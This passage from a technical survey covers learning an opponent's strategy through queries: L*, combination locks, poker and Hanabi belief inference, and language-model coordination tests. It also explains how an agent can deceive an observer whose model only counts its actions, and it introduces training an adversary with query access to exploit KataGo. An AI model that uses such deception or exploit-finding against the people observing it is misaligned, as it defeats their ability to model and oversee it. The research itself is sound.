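Each counterexample forces the next proposal to have at least one more state, and no proposal has more states than the smallest correct machine. Learning a machine with n states therefore takes at most n equivalence queries. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) gives the number of output queries as order mn² when there are two possible moves and counterexamples have length at most m. *Model Learning* (2019), a survey, lists later variants that need only order kn² + n log m, where k is the number of possible moves. L* can also handle games with more than two actions if the table stores the agent's action instead of a yes or no, a change that *Learning Universally Quantified Invariants of Linear Data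 Structures* (2013) describes as straightforward.

### Who can answer an equivalence query

An equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences at once, so it goes beyond query access. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. A learner therefore cannot confirm a proposal with output queries unless it knows a limit on the number of states.

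Someone who already has the policy can check a proposed machine against it. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, do this for agents that see only part of their surroundings. They start with a long table of observation histories and actions, use it to answer output queries, and compare each proposed machine with it. They use L* because the resulting machine is far smaller than the table and easier to understand. In their example, a robot must reach one of four cells but can't tell two of the others apart. The learned machine moves it right while it sees the ambiguous reading and down once it sees the cell above the target. Where a sequence of observations can never occur, the machine may do anything, which helps keep it small.

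A learner without the policy can replace equivalence queries with random tests, as Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, explains. It draws random sequences, compares the agent's action with the proposal's prediction, and treats any mismatch as a counterexample. Suppose the learner accepts a probability of at most δ of ending up with a machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences. The number of tests for the i-th proposal is then

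(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 369 tests for the first proposal and 439 for the second. The guarantee covers only sequences drawn from the test distribution, so an opponent that chooses its moves deliberately might find the remaining errors immediately.

### The combination lock

A machine with few states can still be almost impossible to identify from output queries. Suppose an agent cooperates unless its partner's first 20 moves exactly match a secret sequence, after which it defects forever. The agent needs 22 states: 20 to track how much of the sequence the partner has entered correctly, one for a partner who has made a mistake, and one for a partner who has completed the sequence.

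There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. In Angluin's proof for this kind of machine, an adversary has not yet settled on a combination and makes the agent cooperate after every query. Each query rules out at most one combination, so a learner may need 1,048,575 queries before only one remains. Each attempt takes 21 rounds, including the one that shows the agent's response, so the learner may need about 22 million rounds. Each additional move in the combination roughly doubles the number of rounds.

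The combination is hard to learn because almost every answer is the same. Twenty bits are enough to specify it, and an answer can carry one bit if cooperation and defection are equally likely. But the chance that the first answer is a defection is less than one in a million, so that answer carries only about 0.00002 bits on average.

A learner that can read the transition table can easily find the combination with an ordinary graph search. The table has 22 states and two moves, so it contains 44 transitions. The learner follows both transitions from the initial state, then does the same from each newly reached state, noting which move led there. When it reaches the state in which the agent defects, it traces the moves back to the start. The search looks at each transition at most once.

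The search depends on having the table. A program could store only a cryptographic hash of the combination and compare it with a hash of the partner's moves. The source code would be easy to read, but the reader might still have to try the combinations one by one. Running the code privately would still be much faster than playing the games.

An equivalence query also reveals the combination. If the learner proposes a machine that always cooperates, any counterexample must begin with the combination, because the agent never defects otherwise. L* can then work out the other states. For n = 22 and m = 20, the order mn² is about 9,700 output queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with more than a million when using output queries alone. Replacing the equivalence query with random tests would rarely work, since 369 random sequences of 20 moves would miss the combination 99.96% of the time.

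Equivalence queries are less useful if the learner can propose only other combination locks. A hostile teacher can then answer each wrong guess with the guess itself, which rules out only that guess. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this worst case depends on how the teacher chooses counterexamples. If the teacher picks at random between the two sequences on which the proposed and true locks disagree, each wrong guess has a one in two chance of revealing the correct sequence. In general, L* needs both kinds of query. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites proofs by Angluin that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all finite-state machines from either kind alone.

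### Learning without a reset

In a real match, the learner can rarely make its opponent start again. Rivest and Schapire's *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1989) gives algorithms for this situation. A *homing sequence* is a series of moves that may leave the opponent in different states, but the opponent's actions during the sequence reveal which state it ends in. The learner can then continue its experiments from a state it recognises, without returning to the start.

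For tit-for-two-tats, a single c is a homing sequence, because it leads to state 1 from every state. The learner doesn't know this in advance, so it has to infer a homing sequence while it learns the machine. It still needs counterexamples to its wrong proposals.

For grim trigger, d is also a homing sequence because it always leads to state 2, but the learner can't leave that state. Methods without a reset can fully identify a machine only if the learner can keep returning to its states. If some moves are irreversible, the learner may end up with an accurate model of only the part in which it is trapped.

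In a *permutation automaton*, by contrast, no move sends two different states to the same state, so repeating any sequence of moves often enough undoes its effect. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, also by Rivest and Schapire, gives a procedure for learning such machines. Its running time depends on the number of tests that give different information, which can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states. Halm (2021), in *hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines*, shows that a more recent method for learning without resets does not always finish, and fixes it for cases where a homing sequence is available.

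### Learning while the score counts

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) adapted L* to opponents in repeated games. Their learner has no teacher, so it infers a machine from the opponent's behaviour during play. A move that contradicts the current model serves as a counterexample. The learner then computes the best strategy against the model.

In a long game, finding that strategy means finding the cycle through the machine's states that has the highest average payoff per round. Against tit-for-two-tats, always cooperating earns 3 points per round. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, because the agent never sees two defections in a row and so keeps cooperating. Identifying the machine therefore gains the learner an extra point per round.

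A learner can keep a wrong model of the agent because its own play never tests that model, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. For example, a learner that believes the agent is playing grim trigger keeps cooperating. If the agent is actually playing tit-for-two-tats, it cooperates too, and the learner sees no evidence against its model. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) therefore replace the single model with a probability distribution over several. Their learner values each move for both its expected long-run payoff and what it would reveal about the agent. In their experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this method did better than other ways of exploring.

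A small calculation shows what such a learner has to weigh. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-two-tats with probability p and grim trigger otherwise, and 100 rounds remain. Always cooperating earns 300. Starting to alternate earns 400 against tit-for-two-tats. Against grim trigger it earns 103, if the learner switches to permanent defection as soon as it sees the punishment. Alternating is the better choice if

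400p + 103(1 − p) > 300, which gives p > 0.66

So the learner should test the opponent only if it is about two-thirds sure that the opponent is forgiving. A reset would remove the risk and make testing worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

### How well language models infer an opponent's strategy

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested whether language models can work out hidden rules by experiment. In one of their six tasks, the model plays against a program with an unknown strategy. It plays one or two complete practice games, then a game that counts. The result is the model's score in that game as a percentage of what the best possible strategy would earn. The human participants, students of mathematics, physics and computer science, played only four of the harder opponents.

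| Opponents | Practice games | Best language model | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (fixed strategy) | 1 | 79% | 88% |
| Easy (fixed strategy) | 2 | 83% | 98% |
| Hard (changing strategy) | 1 | 35% | 65% |
| Hard (changing strategy) | 2 | 52% | 100% |

The students made much better use of the second practice game than the 19 language models, whose average improvement from it was negligible. On two of the other tasks, circuits and ciphers, three strong models did about as well when they received all the answers at the end as when they received each answer immediately. They apparently made little use of earlier answers when choosing their next query, whereas L* bases its queries on them, and this may explain why a second game helped so little. Yin and colleagues ran these tests in July and August 2025, so the results describe models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than current ones.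 They also acknowledge that the benchmark lacks a statistical analysis.

To judge how efficiently the models explore, Yin and colleagues estimate the minimum number of queries each task requires. For a deterministic opponent with S states and |A| actions, their estimate is on the order of S·|A| output queries. This can't be right in general. For the combination lock, it gives about 22 × 2 = 44 queries, whereas Angluin's bound is 1,048,575. The transition table has 44 entries, so the estimate describes the work of reading the machine rather than querying it. L* avoids the exponential number only by using equivalence queries, which the estimate leaves out and the benchmark does not offer. The error doesn't affect the measured scores, but the estimate is not a reliable standard for how quickly a player should identify an opponent with memory.

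### Deceiving an observer who counts actions

An agent that knows someone is learning from its actions can choose actions that mislead the observer. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study observers who look only at how often the agent has taken each action. Their main example is an observer who always picks the action that would have earned the most against the agent's past actions. This would be sensible if the agent chose each action independently from fixed probabilities.

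In one game, the agent picks heads or tails, and the observer tries to guess which. The observer wins 1 from the agent for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, but can also sit out for a tiny reward. An agent that announces fixed probabilities and sticks to them can at best break even, which it does by choosing each side half the time.

Now suppose the agent alternates, starting with tails. The observer has no data in the first round, so it guesses heads by default and loses. It guesses tails in the second round, having seen one tails, and loses again because the agent plays heads. The counts are now equal, so the observer sits out the third round. The agent plays tails, which puts tails ahead, so the observer guesses tails in the fourth round and loses to heads. The observer continues to sit out odd rounds and lose even ones, so the agent wins 51 points over 100 rounds.

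Ahmadi and colleagues call the agent's gain over the best announced strategy the *deception bonus*, which is 51 here. The agent's strategy is a machine with two states, and anyone who looked at the order of its actions would soon suspect the pattern. The deception works because the observer's model can't represent that pattern. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the counts would remain consistent with a fair coin.

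The bonus depends on the game. It is zero if the observer has a dominant action, because the agent then can't change the observer's choice. In random games, Ahmadi and colleagues found that the average bonus was much larger when one player's gain was the other's loss than when the players' interests could overlap.

Planning a deception can be difficult even for an agent that knows the observer's rule exactly. An agent with few actions can compute the best sequence by working through the possible action counts, but in general, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. In one family of games, the observer rewards the agent only when the agent's past actions balance exactly, and reaching that balance can take at least 12,901 rounds with four balancing actions.

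If the agent doesn't know the observer's rule, it has to identify the observer in turn. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm for an observer who remembers only the last m rounds and follows one of several known rules. For each rule, the algorithm computes a sequence of actions that would work well against it. It then tries the sequences repeatedly and increasingly favours those that do well. In the long run, the agent's payoff is at least about half of what it could get if it knew the rule. The algorithm assumes that the agent has a "blank" action, which gives both players a payoff of zero and, when repeated m times, clears the observer's memory without the observer's cooperation.

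## Poker and Hanabi: inferring hidden cards by querying a policy

Counting an agent's actions can also mislead an observer when those actions depend on hidden information. A poker player's bet depends on their private cards, so it is evidence about those cards. To interpret the bet, an observer has to know what the player would have done with other cards.

### What a raise means

In a small betting game, two players each put one chip into a pot and draw a card from their own three-card deck, which contains an ace, a king and a queen. The opponent acts first. It can fold, which gives up the pot without showing the card, or raise by adding another chip. The learner can then fold, or call by matching that chip. After a call, both players show their cards. The higher card wins the pot, and equal cards split it. Two possible opponents use these policies:

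| Opponent's card | Chance that a cautious opponent raises | Chance that a bluffing opponent raises |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | 1 | 1 |
| King | 0.5 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 0.5 |

The three cards are equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each card after a raise is proportional to how often the opponent raises with it. For the cautious opponent, this gives

P(ace | raise) = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0) = 2/3

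and a probability of 1/3 for the king. A raise by the bluffing opponent also means an ace with probability 2/3, but otherwise it means a queen. Both opponents raise half the time overall, so the raise rate cannot tell them apart.

The difference matters to a learner who holds a king. After the raise, the pot holds three chips, and calling costs one. Compared with folding, a call gains 3 chips if the learner wins, gains 1 if the cards are equal and loses 1 if the opponent has the ace. On average, calling loses 1/3 of a chip against the cautious opponent (−2/3 + 1/3) and gains 1/3 of a chip against the bluffing opponent (−2/3 + 3 × 1/3).

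To choose correctly, the learner needs the opponent's probability of raising with each of the three cards, although the opponent holds only one. A learner with query access can query the policy for all three. The other two cards are on-path observations, since the opponent regularly draws them in other hands, but a learner who only watches can't see which card went with which action.

If both players drew from one deck, the learner's own card would narrow down what the opponent could hold. A learner holding the king would know that the opponent has the ace or the queen, and would see the cautious opponent raise half the time and the bluffing one three-quarters of the time. In a 52-card deck, each card the learner holds rules out a much smaller share of the opponent's possible hands.

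### Local best response

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can bet any number of remaining chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead measured how much a simple opponent with query access could win. Their method, *local best response*, plays ordinary hands against a poker program and queries the program's policy to infer which cards the program may hold.

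There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The method starts by giving equal weight to each pair that does not include a card it holds itself, which leaves 1,225. Whenever the program acts, the method asks how likely that action would have been with each pair, and updates the weights:

new weight of a pair = old weight × probability of the action with that pair

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is the same calculation as in the three-card game, and it is exact because the method uses the program's true probabilities.

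To choose its own action, the method looks one step ahead. It assumes that the program may fold in response to a bet, but that otherwise nobody will bet again. If w is its chance of winning against the current weights, then

value of calling = w · pot − (1 − w) · cost of calling

For a bet or raise of b chips, it asks how often the program would fold with each pair. Let f be the overall chance of a fold, and let w′ be the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Then

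value of betting = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + b) − (1 − w′) · (cost of calling + b)]

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to match and the method has a 60% chance of winning. Betting nothing is worth 6 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 40% of the time, and the method would win 45% of the time when the program stays in, the bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5) = 6.1 chips. The bet is slightly better, even though the hands that stay in are stronger on average. If no action is worth more than zero, the method folds.

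Querying the policy takes most of the computation. With n bet sizes to consider, a hand takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as ordinary play, or 74,257 times for the 56 sizes in the largest tests. For a program that computes its strategy for all private hands at once, the factor is about n + 1. In the experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to about eight hours with 56 bet sizes, and half an hour when the method could only fold or call.

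Local best response is a legal poker strategy, so its average winnings against the program are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound holds even if the lookahead is crude, though it may then be too low to be useful.

### How close the bound comes

Lisý and Bowling checked the method on a player who always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Poker researchers measure winnings in *big blinds*, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Both players begin with 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the public cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It makes this bet in half of all hands and wins three-quarters of the time, so it earns

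0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response earned only 34 when it could bet in every round. It bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, although later cards could still lower that chance. It earned 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round. An evaluator can therefore try several such restrictions and keep the highest result.

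Local best response revealed large weaknesses in programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2016, the top three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response won at least 3.3 big blinds per hand from Act1, 4.0 from Slumbot and about 5 from two earlier programs, Hyperborean 2013 and 2014. A program that folded every hand would have lost only 0.75. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

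The programs could be close to each other but far from equilibrium because they had similar flaws and did not search for each other's. Each had solved a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical, and an opponent that distinguishes those hands can exploit this. Most of the losses remained even when the method used only bet sizes that the programs were prepared for, which suggests that grouping hands was the main cause.

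These figures describe programs from 2013 to 2016. Later programs such as DeepStack and Libratus work out parts of their strategy during play. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepStack beat ten of eleven professionals by a statistically significant margin and that Libratus beat a team of four specialists. Lisý and Bowling's method can also test such programs if they can supply their probabilities for every possible private hand within a few minutes.

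### When the whole strategy is available

Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, so a player never has more than three actions to choose from. The game has about 10^14 decision points, but researchers have been able to compute exact best responses since 2011. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each point where the responding player must act, it weights the opponent's possible hands by how likely the opponent's strategy was to reach that point with each hand, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. In the three-card game, the best response is to call the cautious opponent only with an ace, and the bluffing opponent with an ace or a king.

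Local best response needs the strategy only in the hands it plays, for each set of private cards the opponent could hold in them. An exact best response needs the strategy at every decision point, which is possible with access to the whole strategy, but that can be very large. The strategy of Cepheus, the program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015, takes up 11 terabytes and took more than 900 processor-years to compute. Reinforcement learning can search for a best response in games too large for this calculation, as it has in Go, but the result is again only a lower bound.

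One of Lisý and Bowling's experiments shows how far local best response and a full best response can differ. They tested a no-limit program that had solved a simplified game, which distinguished every private hand but included only a few bet sizes. In that game, a full best response won only 0.09 big blinds per hand. Local best response lost 0.54, so on its own it would have revealed no weakness. When Lisý and Bowling allowed all 56 bet sizes, the program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as the nearest size in its simplified game, and local best response won 2.4.

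### Learning from hands where the cards stay hidden

A player at a real table usually can't query the opponent, and the record of past hands is incomplete. When a fold ends the hand, nobody has to show their cards. In the three-card game, a learner who folds to every raise never sees the opponent's cards. After a million such hands, the learner would know that the opponent raises half the time, but not whether it is cautious or bluffing.

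The learner can find out by calling. If it knows the opponent must be one of the two, it can identify which as soon as it sees a card that isn't an ace, which takes three calls on average. A learner that makes these calls with a king against the cautious opponent loses one chip on average before finding out. With query access, it could ask how often the opponent raises with a queen and lose nothing.

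Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to use this kind of evidence. It reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, including both players' actions and any cards shown. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, summarises each hand and then combines the summaries. The program trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider collection of its earlier versions and a set of deliberately flawed players.

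The tests used two small games. Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and a policy for it needs only 12 probabilities. One of the flawed players makes an opening bet only with a jack, another only with a queen and a third only with a king. All three open with a bet equally often, so the program has to use other evidence to distinguish them. Leduc hold'em has six cards and two betting rounds. Murgoci and colleagues measured the program's winnings with the record of past hands and with that record masked:

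| Game | Opponents | Big blinds per hand with the record | With the record masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn | New | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc | Used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc | New | 1.16 | 0.52 |

Masking could exaggerate the benefit, because the network had learned to rely on the record. But in Leduc, a similar program trained without a record also won only about 0.5 big blinds per hand from the opponents used in training. The program roughly broke even against an equilibrium player, so it did not become easy to exploit.

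The program had encountered many ways of playing badly in training, so it only had to use the record to identify which of them it was facing, rather than reconstruct each opponent's table from nothing. This is easier when opponents are as simple as these, almost all of which used fixed policies. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that hand-crafting a suitable range of flawed opponents may be harder for Texas hold'em.

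### Hanabi, where the partner sees your cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. Together they try to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point for each card played correctly, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a hint token to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. Playing a third card out of order ends the game with a score of zero.

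In Hanabi, a player can learn more from a partner's action than its literal content. Suppose a player knows that one of their cards, which the partner can see, is a red 1, 2 or 3, and nobody has played a red card yet. If the agreed policy is to point out a red 1 in this position and otherwise to discard, the player can infer from a discard that the card is a red 2 or 3. As in poker, the inference depends on what the other player would have done if the cards had been different, but in Hanabi the unknown cards are the player's own.

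Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, turned this inference into a method called SPARTA. The players first agree on a policy, the *blueprint*. In single-agent search, one player keeps a list of all the hands it might hold. After the partner acts, the player runs the partner's blueprint policy on each of those hands and removes any that would have led the partner to act differently. To choose its own action, the player samples hands from the list and simulates each legal action, with both players following the blueprint for the rest of the game. It picks the action with the highest average score if that score beats the blueprint action's by more than 0.05 points, and otherwise plays the blueprint's action.

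With one of the blueprints, updating the list took about 2 million policy evaluations per game, in addition to about 150,000 simulated continuations. The searching player only needs to run the policy on situations that did not happen, not understand its weights. If the policy has a memory, the player also needs the memory's contents for each possible hand. It can replay the game from the start for each hand, which requires resetting the policy, or store a separate copy of the memory for each.

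Lerer and colleagues tested blueprints written by hand and others trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows average two-player scores for one of each, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (handwritten) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| SAD (trained) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

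The previous best score was SAD's 24.08, less than one point below the maximum. An improvement of half a point closes about half of that gap. Part of the gap can't be closed, because some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible.

SPARTA also comes with a guarantee. For a game of at most T moves, with |A| possible actions, a score range of Δ and N simulations per move, search lowers the expected score by no more than

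2 · T · Δ · |A| / √N

Two-player Hanabi offers up to 20 actions per move, and a typical game lasts about 65 moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the formula bounds the loss at 650 points, but the maximum score is only 25. Lowering the bound to one point would take more than 4 billion simulations per move. The theorem shows that the method is sound as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from the experiments.

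### When both players search

If both players search separately, each one's inferences go wrong because each assumes that the other is following the blueprint, when a searching player sometimes departs from it. The blueprint may then rule out the hand that the player actually holds.

SPARTA's multi-agent search avoids this by making the search procedure part of the agreement. After one player acts, the partner repeats that player's search with the same random seed. The partner doesn't know which cards the acting player could see, so it has to repeat the search for every hand that player might have seen, given what both players know. In two-player Hanabi, there can be nearly 10 million such hands.

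The players therefore agree on a maximum number of possibilities to check. They can also wait for later hints to shrink the list. For example, if a move has 10 million possible explanations when a player makes it, a later hint might reduce them to 100,000, few enough for the partner to check. A player follows the blueprint while their partner's earlier searches would still take too much computation to reproduce. With a limit of 10,000, players could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% for a single searcher, but they needed about 1,000 times as many simulations. With SmartBot, computing time rose from 2 to 90 processor-core hours per game.

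### Learning what the cards probably are

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of possible hands with a neural network. Given the game so far, the network predicts the player's own cards one at a time, from oldest to newest. Hu and colleagues trained it on simulated games between copies of the blueprint, using the true cards as the correct answers. Most of the computation for inference therefore happens during training instead of during the match. The search still needs the partner's policy to simulate what happens next, but it saves further time by stopping each simulation after a few moves and estimating the final score.

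| Cards per hand | Blueprint | Exact list | Learned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds per game) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7, with fewer hints | 23.67 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

The network is reliable only in situations like those it trained on. Search can lead the game into positions the blueprint rarely reached, where the network's predictions may be poor. The five-card score fell from 24.48 to 24.34 when both players searched independently, using learned beliefs that assumed a blueprint partner.

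Keeping the searching players close to the blueprint reduces this problem. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, let both players search, but adjust the blueprint instead of replacing it:

new weight of an action = blueprint probability × exp(η × estimated score)

The step size η determines how much the search can change the policy. If it is too small, the players miss improvements, and if it is too large, their beliefs about each other become inaccurate. With a well-chosen value, this *mirror descent search* scored 24.62 in five-card Hanabi and took about 2 seconds per move. SPARTA's multi-agent version scored 24.61 and took 450 seconds. A method from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) also scored 24.62 and took 180 seconds.

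Mirror descent search is faster than SPARTA's multi-agent search because each player plans only for the situation it is in. SPARTA's search spreads its computation over everything the other player might have seen, which becomes less practical as more information is hidden. For the same reason, methods that consider every private hand are more manageable in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible two-card hands.

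### When nobody has the partner's policy

All these Hanabi methods use the partner's actual policy, and Lerer and colleagues state that SPARTA assumes perfect knowledge of it. This assumption can hold for two copies of a program or robots from the same company, but it usually doesn't hold for strangers. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) describes agents that score well with copies of themselves but close to zero with unfamiliar partners.

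One substitute is a model trained on records of human play. However, if a real partner does something that the model would never do with any of the possible hands, SPARTA removes every hand from its list and has nothing left to search. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) identify this problem for search with human partners in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A simple fix would be to assume that the partner acts at random a small part of the time. An action the model would never take would then be equally likely with every hand, so the player would learn nothing from it but could continue. Jacob and colleagues instead use a learned belief network, much like the one in learned belief search, and return to the imitation policy if the network produces no valid hands.

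A model of human play, trained on about 236,000 online games, served as the blueprint. Search then multiplied the blueprint's probability for each action by exp(score/λ), the same kind of adjustment that mirror descent search makes. A large λ keeps the player close to human habits while still discouraging large losses. At λ = 10, a difference of half a point in the estimated score changes an action's relative weight by only 5%, but a loss of 15 points cuts it by 78%.

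Two copies of the imitation policy averaged 8.8 points, partly because they sometimes copied people's mistakes. When both players searched with λ = 2, they averaged 21.6, and the method's top choice matched 62% of human moves, versus 64% for imitation alone. Search without this restraint averaged 20.2 points but matched only 25% of human moves. The restrained version is the better candidate for playing with people, but Jacob and colleagues measured its scores only with other programs.

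A model can also be wrong about what an action means, even when it correctly predicts how often the action occurs. This error is harder to notice because the list of possible hands doesn't become empty. A poker player who mistakes the bluffing opponent for the cautious one sees raises exactly as often as expected. The player keeps folding kings, and can discover the mistake only by calling with an ace and being shown a queen.

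### Playing with strangers in 2025 and 2026

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a standard test for playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. They trained human-like agents on more than 100,000 two-player games, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Participants receive 1,858 of these games and can play 1,000 test games with the agents over the internet, but they can't ask what an agent would have done with other cards.

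| Method | Data about people | Average score with the human-like agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 1,858 games | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | No game records | 5.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | A description of how people play | 9.91 |
| Reinforcement learning with copies of itself | None | 10.16 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
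| Best response to an imitation policy | All the training games | 22.59 |

The human-like agents averaged 22.76 points with each other. A best response to a model of human play came close to this when the model had learned from the full collection of games, but it lost more than three points with the smaller sample. In that case, *off-belief learning* did better without any human data. It trains an agent to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent does not depend on private conventions. But the agent also ignores any convention its partner establishes during the game.

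DeepSeek-R1 improved when given written conventions, but its median score was still zero, and it played only 100 games. Dizdarević and colleagues call play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, unsolved. Their test agents also only approximate human players. Each two-player agent's most likely action matches the human's choice 63% of the time, and all the training games come from players who use one family of conventions.

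Newer language models have similar trouble in much simpler games, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points together, and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, but they have not agreed what it means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5 points and leaves them with a certain 5. If Bob would interpret the light correctly with probability p and always guesses, signalling is better only if

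10p − 10(1 − p) > 5, which gives p > 0.75

Players who have not agreed on a convention have little reason to be confident about what a signal means. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean the dog and called this the natural convention. Mismatched assumptions about conventions also caused most failures in a small version of Hanabi. For example, the player receiving a hint might assume it marked a card to play when the partner had not meant that.

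Hayler and colleagues saw these habits by querying each model 100 times in the same situation. That is enough to estimate one action's probability to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence, by the inequality used for the three-row table. The players could not query each other this way. Gemini 3 Pro used the light consistently, so a partner who could query it with a cat and then a dog would have learned its convention in two queries.

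Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not make up for the missing information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this instruction but only about 5% of the time with it. Given the instruction, it almost always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

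A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped the models consistently remove the wall and collect the certain 5 points. But in games where the players had time to establish a convention, the same instruction made them keep choosing the safe option instead of establishing one.

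## Go: finding a strong player's weaknesses through queries

Querying an opponent's policy in Go can reveal which mistakes the opponent will make, though not hidden information, since both players see the whole board. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player captures an opposing group by filling the last of them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs are far stronger than any human, yet researchers with query access have found ways to beat them that would not fool an amateur.

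### A fixed opponent as part of the environment

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher ones. The standard methods assume that the environment follows fixed rules, which is false if an opponent is learning at the same time. But if the opponent's policy π stays the same, its replies are just another random feature of the environment. When the learner takes action a in state s, the chance that it next has to act in state s′ is

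P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is the opponent's reply, and T is the chance that the two actions lead to s′ under the rules of the game. The best policy in this environment is a best response to the opponent. For example, against the three-row agent in the prisoner's dilemma, a reinforcement learner could learn by trial and error that always cooperating earns the most, without estimating the three rows.

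In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this idea to look for a player's weaknesses in games where an exact best response is too large to compute. Their method, *approximate best response*, combines reinforcement learning with a look-ahead search that uses the opponent's policy to predict its replies. A neural network learns to evaluate positions, so the method doesn't need the poker-specific rule that local best response relies on.

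A test compared the two methods in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, where the winnings of a perfect best response were known. Against a player who acts at random, the learned method won 99% of that amount and local best response won 65%, because exploiting random play takes planning several steps ahead. Against a player who always calls, the learned method won only 69% and local best response won 99%, because local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is the right assumption for that opponent.

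A best response can be calculated exactly in Leduc hold'em but not in Go. Learning is a slow way to find one when exact calculation is possible. In Leduc hold'em, the learned method took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation, which took 30 microseconds.

Exploitability is also a crude measure in games like chess and Go, which have no chance or hidden information. A best response wins every game against a strong deterministic player with a single losing line, and also against a player who always resigns, so the two are equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a winning strategy.

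### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo normally combines the network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on promising moves. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

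They trained an *adversary*, a program trained only to beat one fixed opponent, the *victim*. KataGo's weights are public, but the adversary had only query access to the victim's network, and during the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

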